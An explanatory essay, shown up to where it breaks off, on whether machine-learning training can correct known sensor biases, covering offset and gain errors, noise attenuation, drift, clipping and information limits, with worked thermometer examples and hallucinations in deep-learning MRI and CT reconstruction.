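# Can Training Correct a Known Sensor Bias? Learned Models, Calibration and Human Perception

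## What is a systematic sensor bias, and what can training change?

A sensor is the part of a measuring system that a physical quantity acts on directly, such as the coil in a resistance thermometer or the photocell in a light meter. Its output, the reading, usually differs from the true value, and engineers divide this error into two parts. Random error varies unpredictably between readings and averages towards zero as more are taken. A systematic bias repeats in the same way under the same conditions, so averaging readings taken under those conditions does not reduce it.

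Many sensor readings now go into machine-learning models, which engineers fit to examples instead of writing rule by rule, and many of the sensors are cheap. *A Survey on Sensor Calibration in Air Pollution Monitoring Deployments* (Maag, Zhou and Thiele, 2018) gives the price of a low-cost air sensor as roughly 10 to 1,000 dollars, against 10,000 or more for high-end equipment. It cites a test of 38 low-cost sensors in which only 17 correlated well with their reference instruments. An engineer who knows that a sensor errs in a regular way might reasonably expect a model to correct for it after enough training. This sometimes works, and understanding when requires describing the error, knowing what the engineer knows about it, and explaining what training changes.

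### The sensor model

The simplest description of a biased sensor is a straight line with noise added:

z = a·x + c + noise

Here x is the true value, z is the reading, and the noise is random error. The sensor multiplies the true value by the gain, a, and adds a constant offset, c. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (Barcelo-Ordinas, Doudou and colleagues, 2019) uses this form and gives temperature sensors as an example.

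A thermometer that reads 3 degrees high has a gain a of 1 and an offset c of 3, so in a room at 20 °C its readings scatter around 23. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, but it is still about 23. Anyone who knows a and c can estimate the true value from a reading z as (z − c)/a. For this thermometer that means subtracting 3, which removes the bias but not the noise.

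Unlike offset errors, gain errors grow with the quantity being measured. A thermometer with a gain of 1.1 and no offset reads 11 at 10 degrees and 33 at 30 degrees. The thermometer with the 3-degree offset also reads 33 at 30 degrees, so telling the two faults apart requires a comparison with a trusted instrument at another temperature as well. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues note that one can find the offset by reading the sensor when the true value is zero, since the gain then has no effect.

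A systematic error need not be constant. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, includes in its definition error that "varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements. A thermometer that reads 3 degrees high in the shade and 5 degrees high in the sun therefore has a systematic bias.

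### Other forms of bias

Some sensors have a nonlinear response. Maag and colleagues report this for many particle sensors and for metal oxide gas sensors, which detect a gas by how it changes the conductivity of a heated layer. Manufacturers often linearize the output inside the device, but humidity or temperature can make it nonlinear again. A single offset and gain will then be accurate for only part of the range.

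Other sensors also respond to quantities they aren't meant to measure, so their readings can change even when the intended quantity doesn't. A gas sensor built for nitrogen dioxide may also react to ozone, and the correction formula that Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues list for one such sensor includes terms for ozone, temperature and relative humidity as well as the nitrogen dioxide signal. The OIML vocabulary gives a medical example, in which the pigment bilirubin affects a direct measurement of haemoglobin in blood plasma.

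Clipping occurs when the true value goes beyond the sensor's range and the reading stays at the limit. A thermometer whose scale ends at 40 degrees reads 40 at both 41 and 55 degrees, so the difference between those temperatures is lost. Maag and colleagues explain that at the bottom of the range, below a sensor's limit of detection, noise dominates the signal and different concentrations become impossible to distinguish.

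Drift is a slow change in the bias over time. Oxidation alters the conductivity of metal oxide sensors, and deposits build up on the lenses of optical particle sensors, according to *Low-Cost Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring and Sensor Calibration* (2019). Drift can also happen within one session, and *Drift*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, lists heat build-up in the instrument as a frequent cause. Data sheets sometimes give a limit, and Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues cite electrochemical gas sensors whose gain drifts by no more than 5% a year. The formal definition is narrower than everyday use. The *instrumental drift* entry in the vocabulary drafted by JCGM, an international committee, excludes changes in the measured quantity and in any recognised outside influence, so a thermometer reading that rises because the room is warming does not count as drift.

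Navigation engineers also use "drift" to mean the growing error in a computed position. They compute position by adding up accelerometer readings over time, so small uncorrected errors accumulate into what *Orientation-Free Neural Network-Based Bias Estimation for Low-Cost Stationary Accelerometers* (2025) describes as significant drift in the navigation solution. This can happen even when the sensor's bias is constant. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half that figure times the square of the elapsed time, or 18 metres after one minute.

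### Three senses of "known"

People call a bias "known" when they know only that it exists, when they know its form (such as a constant offset), or when they know its value for each reading. These three cases call for quite different remedies.

Suppose a laboratory knows only that a batch of thermometers reads high. It can trust the readings less or widen its error margins, but it doesn't know how much to subtract. If it also learns that the error is a constant offset, it can estimate that offset, to within measurement noise, with one comparison against a good thermometer. It can then correct every reading by subtracting the offset.

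Knowing the form and even the size of a bias does not always reveal the bias of a particular reading. Imagine a thermometer that reads 3 degrees high in direct sunlight and correctly in shade, attached to a log that does not record sunshine. Even engineers who fully understand the fault can't tell whether a logged value of 23 means 20 degrees in the sun or 23 in the shade. If the two cases are equally common, the best single guess is 21.5. Correcting every such reading to 21.5 makes the average right over many readings, but each corrected value is still wrong by 1.5 degrees. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues cite work showing a similar problem in real temperature sensors, which behave differently outside the place where they were calibrated, with solar radiation among the causes.

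In many arguments about whether a known bias can be corrected, one side points out that everyone has known about the error for years, and the other that nobody can say how large it is in the case at hand. They can both be right. This disagreement is likely when a sensor errs more for some people than for others, because the average error for a group is not the error for a given member.

In its official vocabulary, JCGM notes that a systematic error and its causes "can be known or unknown", and that a correction can compensate for a known one. But it defines bias as an "estimate of a systematic measurement error", so even the laboratory's figure of 3 degrees is an estimate with its own uncertainty. *Measurement Error Models Enable Accurate Correlation of Nanoscale Properties and Structures*, a paper on sizing nanoparticles, likewise cautions that the accuracy of its corrections depends on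 the reliability of the reference data or uncertainty estimate behind them.

Repeating the measurement does not solve this. Nutrition researchers must often rely on people's own reports of what they eat. They can collect repeated reports to correct for random error, but if they suspect systematic error, they also need a reference instrument. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* adds that the reference may itself be imperfect.

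### What training does

In ordinary supervised training, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should produce. Training adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, to reduce the average gap between its outputs and the labels.

A model as simple as w·z + b, where z is the thermometer's reading, can learn to correct the thermometer's 3-degree offset if the labels come from an accurate instrument beside it. If the noise is small, training settles near w = 1 and b = −3, even though nobody told the engineers the size of the offset. If the labels instead come from a second thermometer with the same fault, a reading of 23 is paired with a label of 23, and training settles near w = 1 and b = 0. The measured error is close to zero, but every output is 3 degrees too high, because training reduces error against the labels and has no other information about the true temperature.

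Even random errors in yes-or-no labels can bias a model's estimates. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show that a model fitted to such labels reproduces the true probability plus the share of false yeses minus the share of false noes. If the true rate is 10% and labellers get 5% of cases wrong in each direction, the model's estimate moves towards 14%. The false yeses outnumber the false noes because there are more true noes to get wrong. A larger sample of the same labels does not correct the error.

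Training also leaves the sensor alone. The thermometer goes on reading 23 in a room at 20 degrees, however good the model behind it becomes, and two situations that produce the same reading remain the same input. Irreducible error is the error left to the best possible predictor that sees only the sensor's readings. Gruber and colleagues set out the standard way of separating it from the rest:

expected squared error = irreducible error + variance of the model + (bias of the model)²

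The variance is how much the model's prediction would change with a different training sample. The bias here is the model's own average error, not the sensor's bias. Better training and more data can reduce both variance and model bias. The irreducible term does not depend on the model. In the sunlight example it is 1.5², or 2.25 square degrees, and a larger neural network given the same log would not reduce it.

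Whether an error is irreducible always depends on the inputs, though. Adding a light sensor to the log would remove the ambiguity. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is pure chance to someone who has measured nothing but predictable in principle to someone who has measured every relevant physical quantity. Anyone who calls an error irreducible should therefore list the model's inputs.

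A correction that works in training can still fail later because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If a technician replaces the faulty thermometer with an accurate one, a model that subtracts 3 degrees will give temperatures 3 degrees too low. The surroundings can also change. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues warn that an ozone sensor's correction, fitted at one site, can produce large errors at a site with different temperature and humidity.

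### Where a correction can go

There are four places to correct a biased reading, and for a plain 3-degree offset any of them will do.

Someone can change the hardware by resetting the thermometer's zero, cleaning the thermometer or buying a better one. Metrologists call the resetting "adjustment" and distinguish it from calibration. As OIML defines the terms, calibration establishes how readings relate to trusted values and then uses that relation to turn a reading into a result. Adjustment alters the instrument, which usually needs recalibrating afterwards.

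A calibration step can come between the sensor and the model. It maps each raw reading to the value a reference instrument would have given, here by subtracting 3. Every program downstream then receives the corrected value.

The model's own parameters can hold the correction, as with b = −3 above. When the bias is constant, training may correct for it even if nobody has measured or noticed it.

Finally, the decision rule can change. If a greenhouse alarm should sound at a true temperature of 30 degrees, its owner can set it to sound at a reading of 33. A rule can also leave some cases undecided. Gruber and colleagues describe classifiers with a "reject option", which issue a warning instead of a prediction when confidence falls below a threshold. This can keep a bad reading from causing harm, though it doesn't correct the reading.

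The greenhouse owner's new threshold fixes one alarm but nothing else that uses the thermometer. A correction stored in a model's parameters is easy to forget, and if maintenance staff then repair the sensor, the model will keep correcting for a fault that no longer exists. For the thermometer in the sun, only a change in what the system measures, such as adding a sunshade or a light sensor, removes the ambiguity between warm air and direct sunlight.

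"Calibration" has a second meaning in machine learning. Researchers call a model's probabilities calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A model reading the sunlight log could report a 50% chance of 20 degrees and a 50% chance of 23, and those probabilities would be calibrated even though the thermometer was still as biased as before. A model can also be overconfident even when its thermometer is well calibrated. From here on, "calibration" means estimating and removing a sensor's bias, except where it explicitly refers to probabilities.

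Whether training can correct a particular bias depends on whether the reading still contains the information needed to recover the true value, whether a reference instrument, label or other observation shows what that value is, and whether the bias stays the same between training and use. These conditions apply both to neural networks and to people getting used to new glasses.

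## When does a constant bias do no harm to a trained model?

When all three conditions hold, a sensor's bias in principle does no harm to a trained model. Random error complicates this because it changes the rule the model learns, and a later change to the sensor can make the bias harmful.

### Reversible distortions

Suppose a sensor turns each true value x into the reading z = 2x + 3. True values of 10 and 11 become readings of 23 and 25. Each reading comes from only one true value, so we can recover x by computing (z − 3)/2.

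Any rule that predicts something from true values can be turned into a rule that gives exactly the same output from readings. The new rule first converts the reading z to the true value, (z − 3)/2, and then applies the original rule. For example, the linear rule 4x + 1 becomes 2z − 5. Any rule on readings can likewise be turned into a rule on true values, so the best rule has the same error either way.

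The argument also holds for nonlinear distortions, as long as they are invertible. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves that the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach, is the same before and after any invertible transformation of the inputs. *An RKHS Approach to Estimation with Sparsity Constraints* (2013) proves a counterpart for estimating a quantity, in which the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case error any estimator can guarantee, stays the same. Non-invertible distortions can raise the minimum error but never lower it, as *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) illustrates with a transformation that drops the minus sign from negative numbers.

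These results concern the best possible rule, which training may not find. If the sensor reports the cube of the true value, a straight-line model that worked well on x will work badly on z, because recovering x from z takes a cube root. A neural network can learn that curve, given enough examples. The distortion does not hurt a decision tree, which only compares inputs with thresholds, because a distortion that keeps values in order just moves the thresholds. The problem rarely comes up for a plain offset and gain, because engineers commonly rescale each input to a standard mean and spread before training, which removes both.

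Gain does matter once there is noise, because in the usual sensor model the noise comes after the gain. A weak gain is therefore harmless only when the sensor has little noise. Undoing the gain divides the noise by the same factor, so correcting a gain of 2 halves the noise, while correcting a gain of 0.5 doubles it and multiplies its variance by four.

### Random error flattens the slope

For example, a model might be trained to predict a room's true temperature, y, from a thermometer reading, with an accurate instrument supplying y during training. The thermometer has no offset and a gain of 1, and its random error has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the temperature. If the true temperatures average 20 degrees with a variance of 4, the model learns a slope of 0.8 rather than 1, so its prediction rises by 0.8 degrees for each one-degree rise in the reading.

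The reason is in the formula for the least-squares slope, which is the covariance of input and target divided by the variance of the input. Write the true relationship as y = βx, where β is 1 here. The noise is unrelated to x, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at β·var(x). But it does add to the variance of the readings, which becomes var(x) + var(noise). Dividing gives

fitted slope = λβ, where λ = var(x) / (var(x) + var(noise))

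For the thermometer, λ = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Statisticians call this flattening of the slope "attenuation". *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026) uses the other common name for λ, the reliability ratio. More data will not bring the slope closer to 1, because the estimate converges on λβ. Noise in the target makes the slope less certain but does not bias it. A constant offset in the readings changes the intercept but not the slope.

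The right slope for prediction is 0.8. A reading of 25 is 5 degrees above average, and unusually high readings tend to include positive noise. On average a fifth of the deviation is noise, so the best guess is 24. The error of this rule is 0.2 times the room's deviation from 20, minus 0.8 times the noise, and its mean square is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. A model with a slope of 1 would pass all the noise into its predictions and have a mean squared error of 1. If the temperatures and the noise both follow normal distributions, no rule can have a mean squared error below 0.8, so this is the irreducible error for this thermometer.

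The same slope is wrong as a description of the world. Suppose the target is a cooling unit's daily electricity use, which rises by one kilowatt-hour for each true degree. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the fitted slope is again 0.8. Someone who concludes that warming the room by one degree adds 0.8 kilowatt-hours a day will find that it adds one.

The damage is harder to predict when a model has several inputs. Brown, Weaver and Wolfson (2017) note in *MEBoost* that measurement error can then raise or lower a coefficient or even reverse its sign, and that error in one input can bias the coefficients of perfectly measured inputs.

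Researchers who want explanations therefore have to correct their slopes, and many now face this problem with measurements produced by AI. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) derives the same factor λ for studies that use a model's predictions as inputs to a further regression. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, considers companies that use AI to extract patient variables from clinical notes and sell the results to researchers. Sondhi shows that two extraction systems with identical accuracy scores can bias a later analysis by different amounts. If the seller compares extracted values with hand-checked ones and publishes how they relate, buyers can undo most of the bias.

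With one variable, dividing the fitted slope by λ corrects it, giving 0.8/0.8 = 1. This requires knowing the noise variance, which it may not be possible to estimate from the noisy data. McCoy and colleagues point out that if the true values and both kinds of error are normal with unknown variances, the model is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine the slope. Repeated readings can solve this problem, because two simultaneous readings of one room differ only by noise, and the variance of the difference is twice the noise variance.

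### Does prediction need a correction?

In 1995 the statistician John Buonaccorsi argued against correcting for measurement error when the aim is prediction. According to Brown and colleagues, he reasoned that future predictions will start from noisy readings, so the model should be fitted to noisy readings too. They agree that in simple linear regression with a large sample, the uncorrected model does at least as well on such readings as a corrected one. The same holds for the thermometer, where "correcting" the slope to 1 raises the mean squared error from 0.8 to 1. On noise-free readings, however, the slope of 1 makes no error, while the slope of 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.16.

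Brown and colleagues reply with simulations of a harder problem. Each dataset had 80 observations and 100 inputs, only 10 of which affected the outcome. Their method, MEBoost, allows for noise of a known size. They compared it with the lasso, a standard method that sets weak coefficients to zero and does not correct for the noise, and with CoCoLasso, a variant that does. In the basic scenario, with noisy test inputs, the mean squared error was 10.65 for MEBoost, 11.63 for the lasso and 12.53 for CoCoLasso.

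So one correcting method did better than the uncorrected lasso and the other did worse. Brown and colleagues think MEBoost's advantage here probably comes from an extra tuning parameter, which makes it more flexible. When half the inputs carried no error, the lasso did better than MEBoost on noisy test inputs, at 6.23 against 6.70. MEBoost's clear lead was on noise-free test inputs, at 4.86 against 7.13 in the basic scenario. That is a good reason to correct a model that will later receive better data, but it does little to weaken Buonaccorsi's argument.

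Other evidence for correction has the same limitation. *A general algorithm for error-in-variables regression modelling using Monte Carlo expectation maximization* reports much better predictions from corrected models, but its test compares the true and fitted formulas at the same input values, so the test inputs contain no sensor noise. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, object that testing on error-free inputs changes the meaning of "prediction".

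Jiang and Ma keep the noise in their test readings and find that knowing about it still helps. They build prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, in three ways. The first method uses the known form of the relationship between the outcome and the true value, together with the known distribution of the noise. A "direct" method fits a flexible curve to the noisy readings without using either. A "naive" method puts the noisy reading into the known formula as if it were the true value. All three intervals contained the outcome about 90% of the time, but their lengths differed. For an outcome that followed a sine formula, with 100 observations, the average length was 1.95 for the first method, 2.01 for the direct method and 2.63 for the naive method.

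The naive intervals are long because noise changes the shape of a curved relationship as well as its steepness. A straight-line relationship stays straight when the values are measured with normally distributed noise, if the true values are also normally distributed, so refitting the slope is enough. Noise blurs a wave into a shape that the original formula may not fit. A flexible curve can fit the new shape without any theory of measurement error, though it needs more data.

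The benefit is uneven. With a quadratic formula and 500 observations, the naive intervals were slightly shorter than those from the method that used everything, at 3.94 against 3.97. Jiang and Ma also tested the methods on 669 people, using brain scans to predict a protein level in spinal fluid and, from that, who had Alzheimer's disease. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. The three averages were 0.774, 0.778 and 0.776, too close to separate. Knowing the noise helps here by extracting more information from scarce data. The target is still the outcome given the reading, as Buonaccorsi recommended.

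His argument holds only if the population stays the same, because λ depends on the spread of true values and the fitted rule pulls every reading towards the training average. If the thermometer is moved to a greenhouse that averages 25 degrees, with the same variance, the uncorrected model predicts 1 degree too low on average, and its mean squared error rises from 0.8 to 1.8. The corrected model, with its slope of 1, still has an error of 1, so it is better here even though the readings are as noisy as before.

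### When the sensor changes after training

The sensor can change too. Delaigle and Hall point out that prediction becomes harder when past and future readings have different error distributions (*Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, an abstract with the same title as Jiang and Ma's paper). The table gives the thermometer model's mean squared error after several changes. In the last row, the thermometer read 3 degrees high throughout training.

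| Sensor in use | Model left as it was | Model refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Noise variance rises to 4 | 2.72 | 2 |
| Noise disappears | 0.16 | 0 |
| Constant offset of 3 repaired | 6.56 | 0.8 |

When the noise variance rises to 4, the old model still treats 80% of each deviation as real, although the right share is now 4/(4 + 4), or 50%, so its predictions are too extreme. The error is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.72, and refitting can remove only 0.72 of it. When the noise disappears, the old model's error falls, but its predictions are now too close to the average. For example, it predicts 24 when the room is certainly at 25.

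The same two patterns appear in medical risk models. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues simulated models that estimate a patient's probability of having a condition (*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance of prediction*, 2019). They fitted each model to 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on 2,000 others whose inputs had a different offset, gain or amount of noise. They repeated the test 10,000 times for each of 432 combinations.

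They measured discrimination with the c-statistic, the ranking measure that Jiang and Ma used, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured calibration, which here means how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread correctly, a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

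When the measurements were equally noisy in both settings, performance carried over from the training setting to the test setting. When they were noisier in the test setting, with no change in offset or gain, the average c-statistic fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the median calibration slope was 0.38. When they were less noisy in the test setting, the c-statistic rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the slope was 3.1. A hospital that checked only discrimination would see the improvement but miss that risk estimates for high-risk patients were far too close to the average.

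Adding a constant offset of 0.25 to every test measurement, with the noise unchanged, raised the estimated risks but did not change the ranking of patients. The estimate rose by roughly four percentage points for someone whose risk was near 50%, while the c-statistic stayed at 0.700 and the calibration slope at 1. Doubling the gain, again with the noise unchanged, raised the c-statistic to 0.753 because the signal had grown relative to the noise.

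Luijken and colleagues conclude that the miscalibration comes from differences in measurement between settings, not from measurement error itself. They therefore advise training on measurements like those the model will receive in use, even if cleaner data are available. They add that using a model can change its inputs. For example, doctors who learn that a model relies on body weight may start weighing the patients they are worried about, even though the model was trained on weights that patients reported themselves.

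In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) applied this to a model that predicts the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes from age, blood triglycerides, fasting glucose and body-mass index (weight divided by height squared). They tested it on records of 15,464 people from a hospital's medical examination programme, and it predicted about twice as many cases as occurred. They adjusted the baseline risk to correct that overprediction, then asked what would happen if clinics calculated body-mass index from patients' self-reported height and weight.

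Luijken and colleagues simulated reported values using an offset between −1 and 0, a gain between 0.9 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.5, all taken from earlier comparisons of reported and measured values. Discrimination barely changed, but calibration got worse as the differences between reported and measured values grew. In extreme cases the model overestimated risks by a factor of about 1.5. This is unexpected, since under-reporting should by itself lower the predicted risk. The average predicted risk was only about 1%, so they thought the error was unlikely to change clinical decisions and doubted that a new study to refit the model would be worthwhile. The same proportional error could matter a good deal for a condition with a 20% risk.

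The largest error in the table occurs when the thermometer is repaired after training. During training it read 3 degrees high, and the model learned to allow for this with the rule 0.8z + 1.6. In a room where the faulty thermometer read 28, the model predicted 24. A technician then removes the offset without telling anyone. The thermometer now reads 25 in the same room, and the model predicts 21.6. Every prediction drops by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 degrees, which raises the mean squared error by 2.4² = 5.76, to 6.56. Ignoring the thermometer and always guessing 20 would give an error of only 4.

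*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on maintaining machine-learning software, warns that a "silent update" correcting a miscalibrated input can disrupt a model in this way. The thermometer's owner can refit the model to the repaired sensor. Until then, adding 3 degrees to every reading before it reaches the model will bring the error back to 0.8.

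## Which distortions can no amount of training undo?

Refitting works on the repaired thermometer because, apart from noise, each reading still corresponds to one temperature. Other sensors, like the thermometer in the sun, give the same reading for several true values, and refitting cannot recover which of them produced it.

### A clipped reading

Suppose a quantity x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and its sensor clips at 80. Readings below 80 are exact, but a reading of 80 means only that x lies between 80 and 100. With accurate labels and unlimited examples, a model that minimises mean squared error learns to output 90 for every clipped reading, because 90 is the average of the values that produce a reading of 80.

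Those values spread evenly over a range 20 units wide. The variance of an even spread is the squared width divided by 12, here 400/12, or about 33.3. Clipping affects a fifth of all cases, so

minimum mean squared error = 0.2 × 400/12 ≈ 6.7

Training still helps a good deal, since treating every reading of 80 as a true value of 80 gives an error of 26.7. But more examples only give further evidence that the average true value at that reading is 90, a figure that comes from the labels rather than the sensor. If the same sensor later monitors a machine that usually runs at 98 when it exceeds 80, the model will still output 90.

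### A hidden condition

A second sensor has no upper limit, but it adds 2 units whenever a certain condition holds, which is half the time. The average offset is 1, and training removes it by subtracting 1 from each reading. Every corrected value is still either 1 too high or 1 too low, so an error variance of 1 remains. Engineers may know the cause, size and frequency of this fault and still be unable to correct any individual reading. The thermometer in the sun had the same problem. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen at the fingertip, have it in part, since their error varies with skin tone.

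Gruber and colleagues give the general rule for a missing variable. The variance of the outcome equals its average variance when the variable is known, plus the average squared bias from leaving the variable out. Here the first term is 0 and the second is 1² = 1.

The remaining variance can be less than 1 if other information helps identify the condition. If true values are always multiples of 10, a reading of 52 must be 50 plus 2, and the error disappears. A second signal that identifies the condition correctly 90% of the time cuts the variance to 2² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. Repeated readings also help, but only if x stays constant while the condition switches on and off. The readings then alternate between two values, and the lower one is correct.

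### Why processing cannot add the missing information

Information theory has a general form of this limit, called the data processing inequality. Let x be the true value, z the reading, and w anything computed from z, with or without added randomness. Then

I(x; w) ≤ I(x; z)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, the result of a computation on a reading can't contain more information about the true value than the reading did. If an oven is equally likely to be at 60, 70, 80 or 90 degrees, identifying its temperature takes 2 bits of information. A thermometer that clips at 80 cannot separate the top two temperatures, so it supplies 1.5 bits on average, and no program running on its output can supply more.

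The inequality applies only if w depends on x through z alone. A trained model meets this condition when the reading is its only input, because training ended before the reading arrived. Its parameters contain information about which values are common, which is how it arrives at 90, but they contain no information about the present case. The limit also applies at each stage of a longer system, so if an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, discards a detail, a language model that receives only those numbers cannot recover it.

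*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves the counterpart for classification, that processing the data never lowers the minimum achievable error rate. Yet engineers commonly clean up or compress images before classifying them, and this often improves the results.

Turgeman and Tirer explain why with a simple model. Data points in each of two classes scatter around that class's average. A classifier estimates both averages from a limited number of examples, then assigns each new point to the class with the nearer average. Compression helps when examples are scarce because it discards directions that contain only noise. With class averages four standard deviations apart and ten examples per class, their formula gives an error rate of about 30% with 1,000 measurements per example and about 10% after compression to 100. With unlimited examples,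 the error rate falls to its minimum of 2.3% with or without compression.

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one sensor is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when someone could simulate the second from the first. The simulation may process the first sensor's readings and add random noise, but it cannot use any other information about the true value. By this test, a perfect sensor is at least as good as both faulty ones, because replacing every value above 80 with 80 simulates the clipped sensor, and adding 2 whenever a coin lands heads simulates the sensor with the hidden condition.

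For many pairs of sensors, neither can simulate the other. Compare the clipped sensor with one that has no limit but has random error with a variance of 4. The noisy sensor has the lower mean squared error, at most 4 compared with 6.7. But the clipped sensor is better for deciding whether x exceeds 50, because it always gives the right answer. If the threshold is 90, the noisy sensor is much better, because a clipped reading leaves a 50% chance that x exceeds 90. Average error alone is therefore not enough to choose between sensors. A model's output is computed only from the sensor's readings, so it can't improve any decision beyond what the best use of the raw readings allows.

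### Images with missing measurements

The same ambiguity arises when a device combines many measurements into an image. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner samples an image's spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to the picture. Collecting them all is slow, so engineers skip many samples and have a neural network reconstruct the image from the rest. This speeds up brain scans four- to tenfold, according to Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*.

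The null space of a measuring device is the set of changes to a scene that leave the measurements unchanged. If the measurements are weighted sums of pixel values, we can write them as y = Ax, and the null space contains every change v for which Av = 0.

A device might make two measurements of a scene with three pixels in a row. One is the total brightness. The other is a weighted total that counts the first pixel once, the second twice and the third three times. A scene with a brightness of 6 in the middle pixel and 0 elsewhere gives measurements of 6 and 12, and so does a scene with 3 in each outer pixel and 0 in the middle. Adding 1 to each outer pixel and subtracting 2 from the middle one changes neither measurement. The null space consists of this pattern and its multiples.

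*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) divides an image into a component that the measurements determine stably and a null component that they do not. Estimating the null component requires a prior, a set of assumptions about what scenes usually look like. A neural network learns its prior from training images. If every training scene has one bright pixel, a network given the measurements 6 and 12 will put a single bright pixel in the middle. If the scene actually has two bright pixels at the edges, the network removes both and invents the one in the middle. The result still fits the measurements perfectly, so checking it against them will not reveal the error. Researchers call both invented and wrongly removed details "hallucinations".

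### How large must the errors be?

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate limits on these errors. The feasible set for a measurement contains all the realistic scenes that could have produced it, allowing for noise. The diameter of the set is the distance between its two most different scenes. The largest diameter across all measurements is called the "worst-case kernel size", where "kernel" means null space.

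Half the worst-case kernel size is a lower limit on the worst-case error of any reconstruction method. If two scenes a distance D apart give the same measurement, a method that outputs one image must give the same image for both, and that image must be at least D/2 away from one of them. For the clipped sensor, D is 20, so the lowest possible worst-case error is 10, which the guess of 90 achieves.

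Iagaru and colleagues show that a method whose outputs are always realistic and always fit the measurements cannot hallucinate details larger than the worst-case kernel size. They also show that smaller hallucinations are unavoidable. When several realistic scenes fit a measurement and the method returns one image, that image is wrong for at least one of the scenes by nearly half the diameter of that set of scenes or more. This limit applies to every type of network, because the proof uses only the measurements and the set of realistic scenes. Reducing it requires changing the measurement problem, for example by taking more samples.

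A method can keep its worst error small by averaging the candidate images, but the result is less realistic. Iagaru and colleagues saw something close to this when they tested a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on sharpening satellite images. Its errors were near the theoretical minimum, and the researchers concluded that it was predicting values near the middle of the feasible set instead of producing sharp images. In medical imaging, averaging a scan that shows a lesion with one that doesn't gives a scan with a faint lesion, which may be no use to a radiologist.

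Training a network for greater accuracy can also make it unstable. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) show that a network is unstable if it accurately reconstructs two different images whose measurements are almost the same, because a tiny change in the measurements then has to produce a large change in the output. Ordinary random noise can be enough to cause such a change in the output. They prove that, for a large class of problems including the standard mathematical model of MRI, adding just two training images can make a stable method unstable.

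### Invented and missing details in medical scans

Iagaru and colleagues tested these ideas on brain scans with simulated eightfold acceleration. They took a cyst from one patient's image, kept only the part in the null space, and blended it into another patient's image. The new image looked realistic, and its measurements were almost the same as those from before the cyst was added. A U-Net, a widely used image network, reconstructed the brain without the cyst. When they tried this with a mass from another scan, much of the mass affected the measurements, and the part in the null space no longer looked like the original mass. Some abnormalities are therefore much easier to lose than others, even at the same scanning speed.

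Clinical scans can also contain new artefacts even when their overall quality is unchanged or better. Iagaru and colleagues quote a study in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* in which Hakim and colleagues compared standard brain scans with faster ones reconstructed by Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost software. Image quality was unchanged or better in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes resembled disease, but other scans showed no lesion there. The 84.8% is not a rate of false lesions, because an artefact need not be invented anatomy.

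Similar errors occur in other kinds of scan. When researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration used a neural network to sharpen a low-resolution CT image, the network turned one loop of bowel into two and added a structure resembling plaque. These errors became clear only when the image was compared with the normal-resolution scan (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*). Buğday et al. (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, reproduce an earlier example in which a reconstruction removed the evidence of a tear in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

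Engineers can miss such errors because the usual scores average over the whole image. Mai and colleagues calculate that erasing a small stroke lesion of 100 cubic millimetres changes one standard score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, by only about 0.03 decibels. Training a network to reduce average pixel error likewise barely penalizes it for losing the lesion. Of the 263 brain MRI studies they reviewed, only 18 recorded both an image-quality score and a human reader's assessment of the same data. That count is a minimum because some studies may not have reported everything they recorded, and the review does not estimate how often lesions disappear in practice.

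### Can prior knowledge fill the gap?

Real scenes are far from arbitrary. Brains resemble each other, so a network trained on thousands of brain scans can often supply much of what the scanner skipped. Similarly, if three-pixel scenes never have more than one bright pixel, the two measurements are enough to reconstruct the scene. The total gives the brightness, and dividing the weighted total by it gives the position, here 12/6 = 2.

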